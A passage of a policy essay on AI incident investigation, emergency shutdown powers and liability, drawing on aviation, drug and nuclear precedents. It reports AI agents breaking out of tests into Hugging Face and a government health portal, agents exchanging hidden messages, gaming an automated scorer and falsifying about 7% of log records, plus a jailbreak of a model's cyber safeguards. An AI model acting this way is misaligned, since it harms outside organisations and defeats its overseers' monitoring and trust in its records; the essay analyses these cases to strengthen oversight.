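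There seems to be money for this. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) projects that the two companies will each invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or at least $400 million a year between them. That is at least 40 times CAISI's annual appropriation. If developers paid even a quarter of that into a fund controlled by a public body, the body could train evaluators and assign them to companies, and no evaluator would depend on a developer for their next contract.

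## Learning from accidents and near misses

Even a well-funded evaluator will miss some dangers, so an industry also has to learn from its failures. Aviation has one system for accidents and another for near misses, and drug regulators keep monitoring medicines after approving them. The serious incidents at AI companies in 2026 show which parts of these systems the companies lack.

### Investigating accidents to find causes

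Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) fully independent in 1975, because its investigators might have to criticise the Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration. The investigators collect wreckage, flight recorders, maintenance records and witness statements. The airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union can send experts to help establish the facts, but not lawyers or insurers. The NTSB's own staff write the analysis, and its board votes in public on the probable cause.

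Annex 13 of the international aviation treaty applies similar principles worldwide. It makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of an investigation, which may not assign blame or liability. The country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and registered the aircraft can take part. Investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible.

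Annex 13 also restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements, so that people will speak openly. In the United States, courts can't admit an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though victims can still use the underlying facts. The FAA and prosecutors can punish people, but they have to make their own case.

The Department of Transportation must respond to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) within 90 days, but it can refuse to adopt it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Since 2008 the NTSB had been recommending equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’* (2026). The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that a bill requiring such equipment would have prevented the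 collision if it had been law, according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026). The Senate passed the bill unanimously, but it fell one vote short in the House. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Congress was still deadlocked over competing bills in late July.

### Collecting near misses

In the three years before that collision, airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the same airport more than 15,000 times. The FAA had the records but did not act on the pattern. A near miss lets people fix a danger before anyone is hurt, but only if someone with the power to make changes learns about it.

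An earlier crash led to the system that American aviation uses to spread such lessons. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

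The FAA set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Experienced aviation specialists read the reports, call the people who filed them if they need more detail, and remove the names. They send urgent warnings to the FAA and add many reports to a public database.

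A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. This protection excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations, and the FAA can still record the violation. Since reporting is voluntary, nobody can use the number of reports to calculate how often something happens. A rise in reports might only mean that more pilots have heard of the scheme.

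### Watching medicines after approval

Drug companies must tell the FDA about serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, and doctors and patients can also send reports. The agency gets roughly 2 million reports a year. Its staff look for side effects that turn up with one drug more often than with others, then read the individual cases. The FDA can respond with a warning, a change to the label, a new study or withdrawal of the drug.

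Individual reports were a poor way to catch the danger of the painkiller Vioxx. Many people who took it for arthritis were old enough to have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor had little reason to suspect the drug. The clearest early sign came from a large trial in 2000, which recorded 20 heart attacks among about 4,000 patients on Vioxx and 4 among a similar number on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, the manufacturer, argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA couldn't order a new label, so it spent months negotiating one, and the warning appeared only in April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo ruled out the company's explanation.

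In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and further studies. It also told the agency to build a system that searches insurance and medical records, so that it could find harms without waiting for a doctor to suspect a drug. AI could similarly raise the rate of common harms such as fraud in a way that can't be detected from reports of single incidents, so a regulator would need statistics on fraud as a whole.

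### The AI incidents of 2026

The best-documented AI incidents of the year all happened while companies were testing or training models.

| Incident | Event | Developer found out | Those affected were told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents access an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the government |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
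| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |

Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests, and OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour in mid-September.

Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. They had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and taken a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

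OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May, during a training run. In late May, an internal team noticed such messages and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service, and the next day the security team opened an incident. The team fixed the weaknesses it knew about, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response didn't understand that agents had been communicating, and the rebuild accidentally erased the messages. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

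This is the same failure as when United's warning never reached TWA, except that it happened inside one company. A confidential scheme might have helped if someone on the team that saw the messages in May had reported them to an outside analyst. But the analyst would also have needed a quick way to alert the people running the tests.

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a portal that publishes health statistics. It read internal files and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. The Australian government called the impact relatively minor. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* shows that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of runs.

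By the usual count, OpenAI told the government 84 days after the incident (83 in Australian time). It took about 55 days to record the incident and another 29 to report it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the later delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Stricter reporting deadlines could shorten only those 29 days, since recording incidents sooner would require better monitoring.

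The government was slow too. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency responsible took the portal offline five days after the email arrived. By then it had stayed online for 88 days after the break-in, with a flaw that a criminal could also have found. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on the ninth day, after a minister's aide asked whether anyone had involved it.

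### What METR and Redwood were allowed to see

OpenAI invited three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the Hugging Face attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes unusually good access to some of the evidence. The investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also interviewed nine researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

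But OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, and agreed with them on seven questions. These did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into other systems, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would be adequate. The investigation also excluded the missed signs in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how that model had been trained and used.

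The investigation still corrected OpenAI's first explanation, which was that its agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company that believed the first explanation might hide its test answers better but do nothing to protect the scorer.

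They also found falsified entries in about 7% of the records. The ones they spotted were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The AI agents that helped with the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. AI developers need logs that are as hard for a model to alter as a flight recorder is for an airliner's crew.

METR had proposed a broader investigation that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedy addressed the cause. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. Six days on site was enough to establish much of what the agents did, but not why training had led them to do it.

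### Which incidents would the reporting rules cover?

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen weights; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same | Serious harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure; serious cyber breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cyber breach |
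| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a public safety authority | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Hugging Face | Possibly | Possibly, once in force | Probably |
| Medicare portal | Probably not | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Anthropic's test breaches | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly |

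New York's rules take effect in January 2027, so they covered nothing in 2026. The other judgements in the table are uncertain because no court has interpreted these rules.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the breach could count under California's SB 53 only as a case of deception. That requires the model to have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's test measured skill at exploiting software, not willingness to deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than the company. In the Medicare case, there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. Anthropic's breaches seem to have come from tests it had set up wrongly, which doesn't fit the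 law's definition either.

The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing on models that have not yet reached the market. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public two days before the break-in. If OpenAI had released Sol two weeks later, it might have had no duty to report the attack. The deadlines in the EU's code of practice apply only to companies that signed it. Companies that did not sign, such as Meta, must report serious incidents "without undue delay".

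None of the three sets of rules requires a developer to warn the organisation its model broke into. A better rule would require a developer that discovers its model has entered someone else's system without permission, whether or not during a test, to tell the owner within 72 hours. OpenAI would then have had to warn Australia by 15 August, 26 days before it did. Because the deadline would start at discovery, companies would have a reason not to look for break-ins, so the rule would also need to require regular searches of the logs.

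Several bills in Congress would change the rules for reporting incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. It might therefore miss an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would in its original form stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties, though one of its sponsors now wants to keep stricter state laws.

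For less serious problems, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have NIST support voluntary reporting of AI flaws. Of these proposals, it is the closest to NASA's scheme. Employees will need protection from their employers as well as from the government, because AI researchers risk losing their jobs rather than a licence.

### A board to investigate AI incidents

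Senator Ed Markey has proposed a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The board could not regulate, but it could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. It would also collect anonymous reports of near misses. The argument for the board is that AI companies now largely investigate themselves and have a conflict of interest, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a bipartisan bill in November also proposed such a review board.

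The United States has already tried something similar with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in 2021. The board published a harsh report on how Microsoft's mistakes had let Chinese hackers read officials' email. But it had no subpoena power, and its members were part-time, some of them from the industry. The Trump administration dismissed all the members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. A board created by statute, with its own staff and fixed terms for its members, would be harder to dissolve.

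AI companies can reasonably object that a public report might reveal trade secrets or teach attackers how to repeat a break-in. A board could examine everything and still withhold such details, or delay publishing them until the owners had fixed the flaws. It shouldn't let the company decide what to withhold. The training details that OpenAI removed may be commercially valuable, but they could also help explain why its agents misbehaved.

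Legal exposure is a harder problem. Australia's government is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime, and companies face lawsuits over other incidents. When a company faces such risks, its lawyers will tell its staff to say as little as possible. Congress could keep the board's reports out of damages suits, as it does for the NTSB, and limit the use of what employees tell investigators. Victims would lose some useful evidence, but they could still get the company's records through the courts. The protection should exclude deliberate wrongdoing, as NASA's scheme does.

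Markey's board would investigate cyber incidents, so its remit might not cover a model that secretly sabotaged research or helped someone make a biological weapon. If an investigation took a year, as the NTSB's did after the Washington collision, the developer might have replaced the model more than once by the time the board reported. A preliminary report within 30 days would be more useful, and the law should require companies to preserve their logs from the moment they suspect an incident.

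The board would also need someone to act on its advice. The FAA can turn an NTSB recommendation into a binding rule, but no federal agency has comparable authority over frontier AI. Until one does, Congress could at least require developers to answer each recommendation publicly within 90 days.

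## Stopping a dangerous system

Ninety days is too long to wait for a developer's answer if its system is already causing harm. Developers paused some of their own work in 2026, but a government also needs a way to stop a company that would rather continue. An emergency stop requires a legal trigger, an official with the authority to act, a technical way to stop the system, a known operator to receive the order, and a rule for lifting it. The table shows how American regulators met these requirements in three cases. The drug in the table is phenformin, a diabetes medicine that could cause a deadly build-up of acid in the blood.

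| Requirement | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Peach Bottom reactors, 1987 | Phenformin, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger | An air safety emergency that needs immediate action | No "reasonable assurance" that the operator would run the plant safely | An imminent hazard to public health |
| Who decides | The head of the FAA | The NRC | The health secretary in person |
| Means | Airlines keep the aircraft on the ground | The operator shuts the reactor down within 36 hours | Manufacturers end general sales within 90 days |
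| Known operator | Certified airlines | The licensed electricity company | The approved manufacturers |
| Rule for lifting | The FAA finds that the emergency is over | The NRC accepts a detailed plan for restarting | A manufacturer can demand a prompt hearing |

### How the three orders worked

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX before it had proof that the type's two crashes had the same cause. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited new evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking that they might have. Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again. An airline that disobeyed could lose its certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

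The FAA was late, though. EASA's *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019) shows that Europe's regulator had suspended foreign airlines' MAX flights the day before, while the FAA was still defending the aircraft. The American grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required airlines to make corrections to the aircraft and give pilots new training before flying it again.

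The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a tip about sleeping operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant on 24 March 1987 and ordered the plant shut down a week later, according to *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The NRC had to show only that it could no longer trust the people running the plant, not that an accident was close. Loss of trust in the operator would be a useful trigger for shutting down AI systems too, since a developer's monitoring could fail long before its model hurt anyone.

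The NRC had no set criteria for letting the plant restart, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The NRC approved the company's plan, inspected the plant several times and took part in public meetings, an approach the auditors considered reasonable. The commissioners lifted the order after two years. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

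Health secretaries have used the emergency power to suspend a drug's approval only once, for phenformin. Most manufacturers withdraw a dangerous drug themselves, as Merck did with Vioxx. The ordinary procedure for forcing a withdrawal is slow. In October 2020, after a large trial found no benefit, FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. The agency did not order it off the market until April 2023.

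### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, for one of them, write code showing how to exploit it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* relays a report that Amazon's chief executive took concerns to the White House.

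At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night but left its older models available. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow flaw had led the government to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

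The letter cited export rules and did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly Shaky*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller explanation in public. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks claimed that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He considered the flaw serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable.

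Anthropic disagreed. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight other models the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted to redeploy Fable 5. But outsiders could repeat the tests, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

The legal basis was also in doubt. The government used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public consultation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the regulations cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the order covered all foreigners. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone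 who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the model. The government might reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework. But he also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far.

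Allied governments lost a tool that many were using to find flaws in critical systems. A French presidential candidate warned that a country dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". On 18 June four House members from both parties wrote to ask the Commerce Department for its evidence, its criteria for lifting the controls and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five days later an American legal-technology company sued to overturn the order, according to The Next Web (2026).

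The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on future releases. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. According to Spencer Fane, the department's letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

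The episode shows that a company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, which is encouraging. If the flaw had been as serious as Sacks believed, a clumsy order would have been better than none. But the order's terms allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5, and the repair was a better filter, not a way to keep foreigners out. In two pages of the Federal Register, the FAA's 2019 order gave the evidence, the legal finding, the penalties, the condition for lifting the order and the route to court, while Anthropic received almost none of this information.

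### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of a new procedure for stopping dangerous AI systems. The bill covers an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if its operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exempt a new model until at least the following January, because it earned nothing the year before. The department could fix this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days.

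Covered companies would have to be able to cut off a user, stop a model from answering, or shut it down completely. The 15-day reporting duty would apply to four kinds of incident:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
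- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

After such an incident, the department could order a response proportionate to the danger, up to a shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The request would fail if the department did not reply within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

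Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earned $20 billion a year from a model would take in about $55 million a day, so it might profit from defying an order for a while. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more than the fine.

The bill would not have authorised the June suspension, because nobody had reported any of the four kinds of incident. The department would have to wait until one had occurred, even if it had good evidence that one was coming. The FAA needs only an emergency to act, which makes mistakes more likely but lets it intervene before the next crash.

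The bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and lawyers could dispute whether that covers the Hugging Face break-in. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when OpenAI's agents escaped their controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole evaluation qualified. Congress could settle the matter by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects a computer outside the test. The bill would also have to cover unreleased models. In late November it was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, though its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January.

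### How sure should an official be?

An official who waits for certainty will usually act too late, but stopping a safe model also does harm. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a missed danger. Assume for now that stopping the model prevents all the harm. The expected cost of stopping is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of continuing is *pM*. Stopping is the better choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as:

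*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a two-week suspension of a safe model costs its users and developer $200 million, and a dangerous model would do $20 billion of damage. The official should suspend the model if the probability that it is dangerous is above about 1% (0.2/20.2). These figures are invented, and the table shows how the threshold changes with different ones.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Harm that stopping prevents | Stop if the probability is above |
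|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend for two weeks | $0.2 billion | $20 billion | 1% |
| Withdraw permanently | $10 billion | $20 billion | 33% |
| Suspend for two weeks, when people could repair most of the harm later | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | 17% |
| Suspend for two weeks, when attackers can switch to a similar model | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | 50% |

An official should suspend a model on weak evidence if the suspension is easy to undo, but should require much stronger evidence if it isn't. Waiting is less dangerous if the harm can be reversed. At a 5% probability of irreversible harm, the official should suspend the model for two weeks but not withdraw it permanently. The suspension is only worthwhile if someone uses that time to find out whether the model is dangerous.

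The last row resembles Anthropic's account of June. If attackers could get the same help from other models, suspending Fable 5 prevented little.

Good decisions to suspend a model will often look wrong afterwards. Among models with a 1% chance of being dangerous, 99 of every 100 suspensions would be false alarms. Congress should therefore judge an official by the evidence available at the time. It should also be wary of using the formula for the worst dangers. With $20 trillion at stake, the threshold falls to 0.001%, and nobody can tell a 0.001% risk from a 0.01% one. An official could then justify stopping almost anything, so a law should specify what kind of evidence is enough.

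### Open weights, essential services and foreign developers

Since nobody can recall published weights, an order to stop an open model would only partly work. A government could order websites to remove the files and cloud companies not to run the model, which would deter casual users but not an attacker who already had a copy. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This is right about published weights but too sweeping for models like Fable 5, because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint.

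The useful time to stop an open model is before publication, when a delay does little harm and can be reversed. A developer could first offer the model on its own servers for several months, and could still withdraw it if a serious danger appeared.

Abruptly shutting down a model could itself hurt people if hospitals or electricity companies rely on it. Some customers may not even know that they depend on a particular model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to check their internal tools for hidden connections to the suspended models, especially tools that automatically adopt the newest one. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the department consider the risk to critical infrastructure, along with gentler measures such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version. Operators of essential services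 should have to test such a fallback in advance. An order could then give them a few hours to switch, much as the FAA let aircraft finish their flights.

A government may be unable to enforce an order against a foreign developer. The FAA could keep every 737 MAX out of American airspace, wherever the airline was based. A government can similarly ban a foreign AI service and fine a company that has local offices or customers, but it can't switch off servers abroad. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it, but an American company that complied could still train and use the model in the United States.

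### Preventing political misuse

A government that can switch off a company's best product can use that power to punish the company. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic before the June order, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber abilities. These facts don't prove a political motive, but the government had published no standard that could have ruled one out.

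Court review is the usual safeguard, and both the FAA's order and the AI Kill Switch Act provide for it, but it is slow compared with AI. The whole suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, which is shorter than a 60-day deadline for going to court. A better rule might borrow from the temporary restraining orders that American judges issue in emergencies without hearing the other side, which normally expire after 14 days. An agency could stop a model at once on written evidence, but would have to persuade a judge to extend the order beyond two weeks. It should also have to explain why it had not stopped comparable models.

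Judges can help less when an official protects a favoured company by doing nothing, because there is no order to review. The NRC's own inspector general revealed its delay at Davis-Besse. An AI agency would also need an inspector general, with the right to see staff warnings and tell Congress when the agency's leaders ignored them.

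## Courts, liability and insurance

Stopping a dangerous model doesn't compensate the people it has already hurt, but they can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful in advance. Suppose a $5 million filter would remove a 10% chance of a $100 million court judgment. The filter would save the company $10 million on average, more than its price, so the company should buy it even if no rule requires it. Liability can therefore encourage precautions that regulators have never heard of, which matters in AI because developers know far more about their models than officials do.

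The incentive weakens if victims usually lose, and it weakens again if the company could never pay what it owed.

### What a victim has to prove

Most injury claims against AI companies allege negligence, a defective product or both. To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the company owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that courts award damages for that kind of harm.

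American courts are reluctant to find a duty to prevent someone else's crime. A widow has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband and another man. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That defence is weaker if a company had a warning. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes a complaint from a woman whose former boyfriend stalked her. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed his account in August 2025, and that an employee restored it the next day. If she can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, though a company that monitored its users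 less would not have had this record.

A court decides whether a company breached its duty by asking what reasonable care required, and following the rest of the industry is not enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for having no working radio receiver, although few tugs had one, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. The judge, Learned Hand, later turned this reasoning into a formula under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. If a $10 million monitor cuts the chance of a $20 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents $20 million of expected harm and the developer should have installed it. If it cuts the chance by only 0.01 points, it prevents $2 million and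 the developer could reasonably do without it. Nobody can yet estimate these reductions precisely enough to tell which case applies.

Courts often rely on published standards as evidence of reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues argue that this practice already gives legal weight to voluntary standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. If a company ignored its own safety framework, the framework could be used against it in the same way, which gives companies another reason to promise little.

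Proving causation may be the hardest step. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, his parents sued OpenAI. The company blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT and pointed out that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*.

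Victims of a large attack would find it hard to prove that a model made the difference, partly because a civil court normally requires a probability of more than 50%. Suppose a model raises a criminal group's chance of success from 2% to 3%. If an attack then succeeds, the chance that the model made the difference is only one in three. On statistics alone, a victim could win only if the model had more than doubled the risk. Records of what the attacker asked the model could provide the missing evidence, but a developer has no such records once it has published the model's weights.

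The rules on damages leave another gap, because courts compensate people for injuries and not for having been in danger. Many American courts also refuse claims for lost income when there was no injury or property damage. A cyberattack that cut off electricity for a week would cause large losses of this kind.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Under product liability, victims may not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect hurt them. But the doctrine traditionally covers products, not services, and OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

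The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become obsessed with a chatbot character. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claims about defective design and missing warnings proceed. Lawyers disagree about whether she treated the chatbot as a product. National Law Review reads the ruling that way, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties settled before trial.

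Someone who sues over a product's design often has to describe a safer one. That is difficult when nobody can trace a model's answer to a particular piece of programming. The families suing OpenAI focus instead on features the company chose, such as a memory that stores personal details and a tendency to agree with the user. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) finds that courts are increasingly willing to judge software feature by feature. A missing safeguard against cyberattacks might also count as a defective feature.

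Focusing on design also helps victims get around two defences technology companies have long relied on: the constitutional protection of speech, and Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and awarded millions of dollars. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict on 9 June, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed her regardless of the content she saw. Meta expects to win on appeal.

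### How long the cases take

The table lists some of the leading cases over deaths. The last column gives the months from the death to the settlement, or to December 2026 if the case was still open.

| Case | Death | Suit filed | Main ruling so far | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | February 2024 | October 2024 | May 2025: claims may proceed | Settled, January 2026 | 23 |
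| Raine v. OpenAI | April 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026: joined with 11 other suits | Pending | 20 |
| Florida State University shooting | April 2025 | By May 2026 | None | Pending | 20 |
| Soelberg and Adams, a murder-suicide | August 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026: state and federal suits may both continue | Pending | 16 |
| Wan, an epilepsy patient | February 2026 | October 2026 | None | Pending | 10 |
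| Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon | April 2026 | October 2026 | None | Pending | 8 |

None of these cases has reached a verdict, and most of the rulings concern procedure. For example, the April decision in the Soelberg case settled only whether the son's estate could sue in federal court while his mother's estate sued in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

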